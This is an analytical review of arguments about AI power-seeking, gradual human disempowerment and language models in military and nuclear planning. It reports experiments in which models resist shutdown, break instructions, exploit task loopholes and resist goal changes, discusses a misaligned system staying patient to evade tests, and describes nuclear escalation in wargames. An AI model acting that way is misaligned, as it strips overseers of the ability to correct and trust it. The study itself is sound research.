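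Thorstad also attacks the counting method behind the theorem. He imagines engineers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had ten states in the earlier example, it would contain the best of the 13 end states ten times in 13, so most reward functions would favour going there. Thorstad has some sympathy for the obvious reply that a clever agent would see that the ten states are much the same. But he argues that if the number of states on the shutdown side does not matter, then that number was never a good reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

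The number of possible reward functions matters only if a system could easily have ended up with any of them. Thorstad compares this with a man who would help an old lady across the road and would never rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but he does not help her by luck. His upbringing gave him his values, and training similarly shapes an AI system's goals. Turner and colleagues had themselves noted that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

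Defenders of the argument can reply that training often fails to produce the intended behaviour. One developer rewarded an agent for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when it later found plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were simple systems, and that language models understand what people want much better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

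That exchange is weak evidence. It shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan described in a chat, but not what the model would do as an agent, many steps into a task, when a harmful shortcut is available and nobody has pointed out the harm.

Carlsmith's argument also needs less than Thorstad demands. It requires only that some systems in use seek enough power to do great damage and that the effects add up, not that a wide range of agents seek total power. A few careless developers could be enough to meet the first condition. This is a weaker claim about agents in general, but it needs evidence about the systems that companies actually build, which convergence alone cannot supply. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar view through formal analysis. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but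 thinks that it may not predict much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

### Services instead of agents

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone needs to build a unified agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a limited task. A bank could use one system to forecast incoming payments, another to propose an order for outgoing ones and a third to check the cap. None would have a long-term goal that more power could help it achieve.

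Carlsmith's probabilities allow for this possibility. He gives a 20% chance that incentives to build power-aware planners will be weak, mostly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful, for instance if collections of specialised systems perform most tasks. But he adds the condition that these systems do not together amount to a planning agent. If the bank lets the forecasting service trigger the ordering service, and gives the combination a monthly cost target, it may have built an agent even though neither service is one on its own.

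Companies have since built and sold general-purpose agents in large numbers, especially for programming, so there is clearly demand for more than Drexler's alternative. His alternative could still prevail in critical domains, where banks and grid operators have good reasons to prefer narrow tools that they can check one at a time. Drexler's argument is therefore more useful as design advice than as a prediction that the problem will not arise.

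### Tests on real models

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models behave as the argument predicts. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models worked through a series of questions and used a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they learned that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be hard to eliminate.

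*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead treats most of the results for twelve of the models as possible evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes resistance in some situations from resistance by a system whose actions would lead to existential catastrophe, and questions whether the experiment is enough to support a claim about the second kind. A model that keeps answering questions may also be putting its task ahead of the shutdown notice. That would be a real fault in an agent, but it would not show that the model was trying to preserve itself.

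Critics often object that such scenarios are contrived. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use, which could hide bad behaviour. But a model may also treat a dramatic set-up as a story and act out the part the story suggests, which could produce bad behaviour, so the objection does not favour either side.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used realistic, low-stakes tasks to reduce both effects. The agents worked through a computer's command line and could do better at certain goals by breaking an instruction. Eight versions of the set-up varied conditions such as whether anyone was monitoring, how clear the instruction was and whether the task could be finished honestly. After adjustment, the agents showed the behaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

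Whether 5.1% is low depends on how often an agent meets such a temptation. If a payments agent met one every working day, with an independent 5.1% chance of breaking an instruction each time, it would have about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in a month. But the researchers chose these situations because they were tempting, so the rate across ordinary tasks should be lower. Breaking an instruction in a low-stakes task is also very different from trying to disempower anyone.

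Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, found even less. They had seven leading models administer a computer system inside an isolated copy of a real working environment, with 2,800 tasks in total under four sets of conditions. They looked for self-preservation, attempts to gain more autonomy, acquisition of resources, changes to the environment and concealment. After they used human ratings to correct for errors in the automated scoring, rates of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly prompted models to do it, so it is unlikely to have missed obvious cases, but a model that was trying to hide its behaviour would be harder to detect.

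Azarm and Wei saw models exploit loopholes in how a task defined success, and resist changes to their goals, more often than they saw them seek power. The researchers count this resistance separately from power-seeking, but it is on Bostrom's list, and goal preservation is one of the few tendencies that Gallow's analysis supports. It deserves more attention than the low rate of power-seeking might suggest, because people correct a system partly by changing its goals.

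In September 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its model Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". The company was judging its own product, and the rating covers only that model at that time. It is broadly consistent with the two benchmarks, neither of which found a model that regularly sought power without prompting. A low-risk model can still misbehave, and several agents went beyond their limits in real incidents in 2026.

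These results count against the view that today's models already seek power whenever they get the chance. They have less bearing on Carlsmith's argument, which concerns systems that plan better and understand their own situation better than the tested models. He also thinks a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well long after its release, until seeking power openly was worth the risk. That makes the argument hard to refute by testing behaviour, because a safe system and a patient misaligned one could both show no power-seeking in tests. But such a result isn't evidence that a system is patient, and anyone who interprets it that way needs a separate reason to believe the system has long-term goals.

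## The argument that people would hand control over, from 2019

Since 2019, several researchers have developed a second argument that does not depend on AI systems seeking power. Companies and governments would give AI systems more work and authority, because each step made sense to the people taking it, until they could no longer take the authority back. A low rate of power-seeking in tests is therefore little reassurance about this risk.

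### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) doubted that a catastrophe would begin with a malicious system surprising its makers. He started from the premise that trial and error works well only for goals people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error cannot help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure that in a few weeks.

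Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and increasing people's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their actual control over resources. Institutions already tend to favour measurable goals. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can search a huge number of strategies for whatever raises the score.

Suppose a bank scores its payments agent on how little cash it ties up and how few complaints it causes. The agent could score well by delaying payments for customers who rarely complain. The bank would probably notice and add the average delay to the score. The agent could then send many small payments promptly and hold back a few large ones.

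Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while by improving the measures and banning particular abuses. As the systems become more complex, people can no longer work out the fixes themselves, so they automate that job too, and the system doing it also pursues something measurable. By then companies might profit by manipulating customers, and police forces might make people feel safe by hiding their own failures. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a time. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

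The second half of the post returns to systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, so training might not remove it. Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen. He worries most about a time when society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A war or a cyberattack could then set off one failure after another. He adds that people who are good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into acting.

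The post describes what failure would look like if developers could not build systems that try to do what people want. In the discussion below it, Christiano wrote that, as his median outcome, he expected people to solve that problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that he doubted a society could stay half in control for long. He thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds that manipulate people for clicks, and that people who could no longer reverse such harms would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. Christiano agreed that a takeover would soon follow the slow decline, perhaps after about a year. He had concentrated on the slow part because he thought it was people's last chance to act.

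### Companies that trade with one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) described how competition between companies could have a similar result. In its story, technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that do not use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the others, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, which Critch calls a "production web", can run without anything from outside.

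People benefit at first because the companies sell them cheap goods. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they need to trace payments. Company boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

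Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and the stricter countries either follow or decline. The ending stays the same because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. He concludes that correcting or shutting down one AI system, or one company, would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

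The ending is the least convincing part of the story. Shareholders need water too, and software that did what they wanted would presumably protect the water supply as carefully as the electricity for its factories. A defender of the story could reply that boards would tell the software to stop consulting them, because consultation is slow and their rivals have given it up. Every board might regret this and still fail to persuade the others to bring consultation back. That explains how boards could lose touch with what their companies do, but not why they would still fail to agree once their own lives were at stake, especially if such a productive economy could feed everyone with a small part of its output.

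### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument from companies to society as a whole. They published it in January 2025, and a version appeared that year at ICML, a large machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
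2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, through actions such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in others.
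6. If they become misaligned together, people would probably end up disempowered, perhaps so completely that they could not meet their basic needs.

The second claim matters most, because it explains how people could lose influence while keeping all their rights. People can influence an economy explicitly through strikes, boycotts and regulation, but their implicit influence is harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer buying a cup of coffee. She can buy it because farmers, drivers and baristas work for their own reasons to supply it, and she can pay because she also does work that somebody needs. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and around 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Most of what the economy does therefore depends on what people want and can do, even when they make no explicit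 demands.

If AI systems did most of the work, money would by default stop going mainly to workers. People feared the same of earlier machines, but those mostly made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to decide which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may also learn to make such decisions, leaving people with no harder work to move into.

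Their figures show how much the economy relies on people now, but not how it would behave if it stopped relying on them, which they say nobody has ever seen. They also admit that many of these systems have no outside standard for measuring how well they serve people. They suggest tracking the AI share of national output separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. If those numbers stayed low for decades, the argument would look much weaker.

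### Why companies would keep going

Kulveit and colleagues identify four incentives for companies to replace people with AI. One is competitive pressure. If AI systems make faster and better decisions about investment or supplies, a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that does not. Another is scalability. A bank needs years to train a good cash manager, but it can copy a payments agent for the cost of the computing power and run the copy all night.

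Gaps in governance add to these advantages. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for their workers, while an AI system brings few such costs. Kulveit and colleagues overstated the gap when they wrote that AI systems operated in a "regulatory vacuum", and governments have since passed more laws. Stix and colleagues describe one, California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents, including loss of control. But requiring developers to report incidents does little to change whether a bank finds it cheaper to employ a person or an AI agent.

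They call the last incentive anticipatory disinvestment. If a bank expects to automate cash management in five years, it has little reason to train new cash managers now, and students have little reason to learn the job. After five years, few people can do it, so the bank has to automate even if the agent is worse than the bank had hoped. This incentive most directly affects whether people could take back control, because it removes the staff who would have to do so.

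Competitive pressure could lead companies to cut human oversight because review is expensive. As an illustration, if an AI system makes 6,000 decisions an hour and a reviewer can check 60, a company needs 100 reviewers to check them all. At $50 an hour each, full review costs $5,000 an hour, or about 83 cents per decision. A rival with one reviewer checks only 1% of its decisions and pays less than a cent per decision. If both companies earn 50 cents per decision before review costs, the first loses about 33 cents on each and the rival makes about 49 cents.

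If one decision in 1,000 is a serious mistake, the system makes six serious mistakes an hour, and a reviewer who checks decisions at random catches one about every 17 hours. If full review catches every mistake, it pays for itself when each one would have cost the company more than $833. If half of the damage falls on other people, each mistake has to do more than $1,667 of damage in total before the company has a reason to pay for full review. If the system improves to one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the company's own loss per mistake has to exceed $8,333 for full review to pay for itself. Full review therefore becomes harder to justify as systems improve, unless the remaining mistakes are much more expensive.

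Instead of choosing decisions at random, the company could have software try to pick out the riskiest 60 each hour. If those included half of the mistakes, one reviewer could catch as many as three an hour, a big improvement without extra staff. But the company would then depend on software to identify the risky decisions, and the reviewer would still have only a minute for each one. The software would probably miss any kind of mistake that nobody had anticipated, so she wouldn't see it.

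### Rich but without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, perhaps because they own shares or receive government payments, but they make a shrinking share of important decisions. The economy grows quickly and looks healthy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art and reach more people than before but have little influence over the countries around them.

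In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by the usual measures. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might stop making things that only people need, as people's share of spending falls. In both cases, markets could become too fast and complicated for anyone to regulate.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is large, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely it is. A small share of a very large economy can still buy a lot of food. People would go hungry only if the prices of essentials rose faster than their incomes and governments let that happen.

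Early trends could also be misleading. The paper includes a simple model in which AI takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. The model only illustrates the possibility, but if it is roughly right, rising wages in the early years would not be evidence that workers were safe.

### How losses in one system weaken the others

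Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another, which people usually expect to correct problems, can just as easily cause harm. Governments regulate companies, for example, and voters and the press put pressure on governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have similar reasons to lobby for that replacement, and they would have more money to do so as they replaced more workers.

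Using one institution to make up for another can also overload the first. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. This replaces their lost income, but they now depend for their living on a government that may need citizens less because it no longer relies on them for taxes. In the paper's terms, this shifts the burden of keeping the economy aligned onto the state.

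The fifth claim plausibly describes how influence spreads, but it does not show that harmful influence usually wins. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and taxed cigarettes heavily, though this took decades and the companies were rich throughout. Kulveit and colleagues might answer that AI could erode the kind of influence that officials, doctors and voters used to push for those laws.

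Kulveit and colleagues are also pessimistic about remedies, which they expect to serve mostly as stopgaps. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax income from AI or limit what AI systems may own. But each measure would reduce profits, and the larger the reduction, the more reason companies would have to get around it. If only some countries adopted it, the others might become richer and more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome, but they still think that people can intervene.

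### When a plain malfunction would be enough

Stix and colleagues cited similar incentives in November 2025 when they warned of a different danger, a "state of vulnerability" in which one trigger is enough to cause a loss of control. This state could arise because people keep granting AI systems more access, or because a system gains access that nobody intended.

Stix and colleagues say the trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a fault in a system that has no wrong goals. Their example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a strange word that almost never appeared in the training data of older OpenAI models. When a user asked what it referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. This did no harm in a chat window, but nobody had predicted it. They argue that nobody can prove in advance that a system has no such faults, so solving alignment would not be enough.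 They conclude that once society is in this state, most paths lead to a loss of control sooner or later.

Much of this conclusion follows from the definition, since a state of vulnerability is one in which a trigger is enough to cause disaster. The open question is whether society will reach that state. Stix and colleagues say it is likely, because capabilities have been improving and companies and armies have reasons to use them. Those are good reasons to expect wider access, but they do not show that access would become wide enough for one fault to get past every other safeguard. In 1979, NORAD's false warning reached several command centres within moments, but separate satellites and radars contradicted it. A society could give AI systems a great deal of access and still keep independent checks of this kind.

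The phrase "sooner or later" also depends on an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a trigger stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one is about 40% over 50 years and 63% over 100. But if the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves each year as engineers learn from smaller faults, the total stays below 2% however long the period. Stix and colleagues point out that the risk can change with every new system or new permission, so it might well not fall steadily, but they give no numbers. Counting how many paths on a diagram end badly can't replace numerical estimates of the risk, for much the same reason that Thorstad gave against counting possible reward functions.

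The claim is much more likely to be true of modest losses than of enormous ones. Faulty software cost Knight Capital about a third of the $1.4 billion threshold used by Stix and colleagues, and the 2003 blackout cost several times that threshold, though power returned within days. Given how much damage ordinary software has already done, it would be surprising if widely used AI agents never caused an event of that size. But this is very weak evidence about whether a malfunction could cause human extinction.

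Stix and colleagues consider avoiding the state of vulnerability altogether the most robust approach, but they find it implausible that society will do so, given the pressures. If it does not, they recommend staying prepared indefinitely, with limits on what systems can do, constant monitoring and emergency plans.

### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Critics of these arguments point out that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. If a company's AI systems worked against its owners, the owners could change the management or go to court. If a whole economy was heading for disaster, voters could elect a government that would change course. And if wages fell, people could live on income from shares in AI companies or on payments funded by taxing those companies.

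*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) replies that people could keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moved elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgment, it loses some of its ability to use that judgment, until nobody has the expertise or standing to contest what the AI systems decide. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers only make them believe their money is having an effect. On share ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's observation that England's landed aristocrats owned most of what mattered at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

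The aristocrats better illustrate relative than absolute disempowerment, since many of them stayed comfortable for generations. They also lost power to other people. The replies do show that legal rights can become empty, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. Even a neglected right to vote could be a way to regain influence, if enough people still understood what to vote for and officials could carry out the result.

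Honest AI advisers might help people understand what is happening. A well-aligned adviser could tell a board that it was losing control of its company, or tell voters what a new law would do. People would also have strong reasons to want honest advice from the systems that run their organisations. The possibility of such advice is a serious problem for Christiano's account of investors and their advisers, which assumes that developers have failed to make AI systems honest. It is less of a problem for Critch, because a warning does not make rivals cooperate. Honest advisers could tell every board that all companies should slow down, but that the first to do so will lose its customers. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done too little.

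*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned systems might handle difficult problems better, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Chin and colleagues allow for something similar, arguing that people might keep control over what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient, for instance, can choose her surgeon and refuse the operation without controlling the surgeon's hands. Delegation to AI is like this only if people can still refuse. The implicit part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that people's refusal may have less effect if nobody needs their work.

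*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge. This objection seems right for visible harms such as unemployment, but it is less convincing for slow changes in who makes decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. If those teams work more efficiently but produce work that fits human values less well, decision-making could begin to shift while a person is still formally in charge of every team. The study also says that deferring to an assistant is not a problem in itself.

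Competition could also make companies more careful. Customers will leave a bank that loses their money, so the bank has a reason to pay for review even if a rival does not. Critch acknowledges research showing that companies have sometimes raced to improve safety standards, and that competition works differently across industries. In the earlier illustration, full review saves the company money whenever each mistake costs the company itself more than $833, and a serious mistake in banking can easily cost more than that.

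This protection works best when mistakes are common and visible, and when the company pays for them. It is weaker if the damage falls mainly on outsiders, as when one bank's shortage of cash delays payments at others. It is also weaker for rare disasters, because customers cannot easily tell whether a company has prevented one or has been lucky so far. Regulators that keep enough skilled staff to investigate can make companies pay for more of the damage.

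Estimates of the overall risk differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 post in which Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, on top of other risks from AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. Both are personal judgements, and no data yet exist to settle the difference. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that organisations will adopt the technology quickly, which researchers who expect slow diffusion dispute.

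## Language models in military planning, from 2023

Armed forces have begun to delegate parts of military planning to AI systems, including language models, while officers keep the authority to use force. These systems can still gain influence over a war, because they help determine which intelligence a commander sees, which options she considers and how long she has to choose.

Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 reports a day and its staff can read 200. A language model picks the 200, summarises them and drafts three possible responses, and the commander approves one. She makes every decision, but she never sees the other 9,800 reports, and she will consider a fourth response only if someone thinks of it. If the model also cuts the work from a day to ten minutes, her superiors may come to expect an answer in ten minutes. All of this can happen even if the model isn't misaligned and doesn't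 try to persuade her.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association applies this concern to nuclear weapons. He warns that AI will leave leaders less time for judgement, and that commanders under pressure may get a list of options that omits creative ways out. Letting one system summarise everything is also dangerous. In 1979, separate satellite and radar reports exposed a false alarm. If one model had combined those reports, a fault in the model could have hidden the evidence that the alarm was false.

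Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The US Defense Department sets its rules for them in Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many new systems before development and again before use. A planning tool that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, because a person decides whether to fire, even if that person has little time to check the recommendation.

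### What armed forces use

The American Maven Smart System combines computer vision, which recognises objects in images, with other kinds of machine learning to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to match an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. A staff of 20 is cheaper and faster than one of 2,000, but it has far fewer people who might notice a mistake or could do the work without the software.

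Ukraine uses several systems, including Delta, to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had decided to accept. If so, people chose the level of risk and the software applied it to very many cases.

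Most of these systems are not language models, and most military decision support is still in development, but language models have been used in real operations. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, the US military used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid on Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's leader, and xAI has agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. In March 2026, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and was supporting the bombing campaign in Iran. These reports are good evidence that the military has adopted Claude, but they do not show how much any officer relied on its output.

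### Early wargames and human players

Researchers outside the military cannot observe classified planning, so they have tested language models in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models in charge of invented nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the simulations escalated early, no model de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the models tended to start arms races. The escalation was often sudden and unpredictable, and in rare cases it ended in nuclear use. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

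Such behaviour is hard to judge without knowing what people would have done. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to write out a discussion among the players or just state what a team would do. The simulated players hardly engaged with one another in these discussions, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences. The models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts, but the experiment does not show that language models are generally more aggressive than people.

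### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer game with newer models. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

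On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions:

- Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender.
- One returned all forces to where they had been before the crisis.
- Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure.
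- Ten involved nuclear weapons, from announcing that their use was under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities.

Payne scored the actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. He also included accidents. When a side chose a nuclear action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

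Accounts of the results disagree about what happened in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for threats, while Axios uses it for actual nuclear attacks. In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals or threats in 95% of the games (20 of 21), and at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, also in 95%. The second figure may overstate how often anyone used a weapon, because it counts every action that scored 450 or more. A tactical strike scores 450, but a threat to destroy cities scores 850, so a side that only made the threat would also count.

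| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the tactical level | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% (twice, both by accident) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% (once, by choice) |

The wins do not include games in which a model played itself. In one of GPT-5.2's two accidents, the model ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the simulation changed the order to an attack on the enemy's cities.

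GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it usually held back and lost to both rivals. The median of its highest scores rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to cities and a final warning) when there was a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and behave dangerously in another.

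Deadlines may not be the whole explanation, since Payne used different stories for the games with and without them. In some of the deadline stories, the model's enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack or overthrow its government, and either threat might lead to escalation even without a deadline. The best evidence that deadlines have a separate effect comes from a story about a race for mineral deposits, in which GPT-5.2's survival was not at stake but it still reached the tactical level in both of its games.

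No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

### What the games can show about real advice

The rules of the game partly explain why no model surrendered. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggressiveness, and a large enough lead won the game. Saving lives did not count towards victory, so a concession usually brought a side closer to defeat. The prompts also encouraged escalation, and one included the claim that success "requires decisive nuclear action". People playing under those rules might have escalated too, but Payne's tournament had no human players.

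However, the differences between models cannot be due to the rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. A government could therefore get very different advice depending on which of these models it used.

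*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, with real countries as the decision-makers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

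These results are closer to Payne's than they look. His two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. That is still well below Payne's 95%, and the remaining gap probably reflects his rules and prompts, and the way each side's escalation provoked the other. A low rate for single answers is therefore limited reassurance about a long crisis in which leaders ask for advice repeatedly.

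Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. The five answers were identical for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. Asking several times could reveal it, but matching answers would not prove that the advice was good. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

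The country that a model advised affected its recommendations more than the wording did. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an older benchmark in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. That benchmark tested other models on a wider range of actions, but the contrast is a reason not to generalise from any single test.

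All of these experiments leave out the person who would receive the advice. A commander might find a suggestion to threaten a nuclear strike absurd and reject it, and it would then do no harm. Companies have also released newer models since then. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He is more concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and he expects them to do more of this as they improve.

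### The case for using models in analysis

Language models could also improve military planning, Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Keay thinks Payne's abstract games offer only limited insight into how a real crisis would develop. In his own simulations, he gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and made it weigh escalation against restraint. He then ran hundreds of versions of scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030.

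Countries in these simulations used nuclear weapons mostly when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their own survival was at stake, and the use usually stayed limited. Keay had reached similar conclusions from exercises with people, which gives the results some support. However, he had also used insights from such exercises to design the simulations, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent.

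Keay argues that nuclear strategy is based on a few historical crises and wargames, and that language models could explore far more possibilities, showing where a policy might lead even if they could not predict what would happen. He considers it risky to refuse this help because leaders would then decide on narrower evidence. Payne also sees promise in simulations, if researchers first learn where the models reason like people and where they do not.

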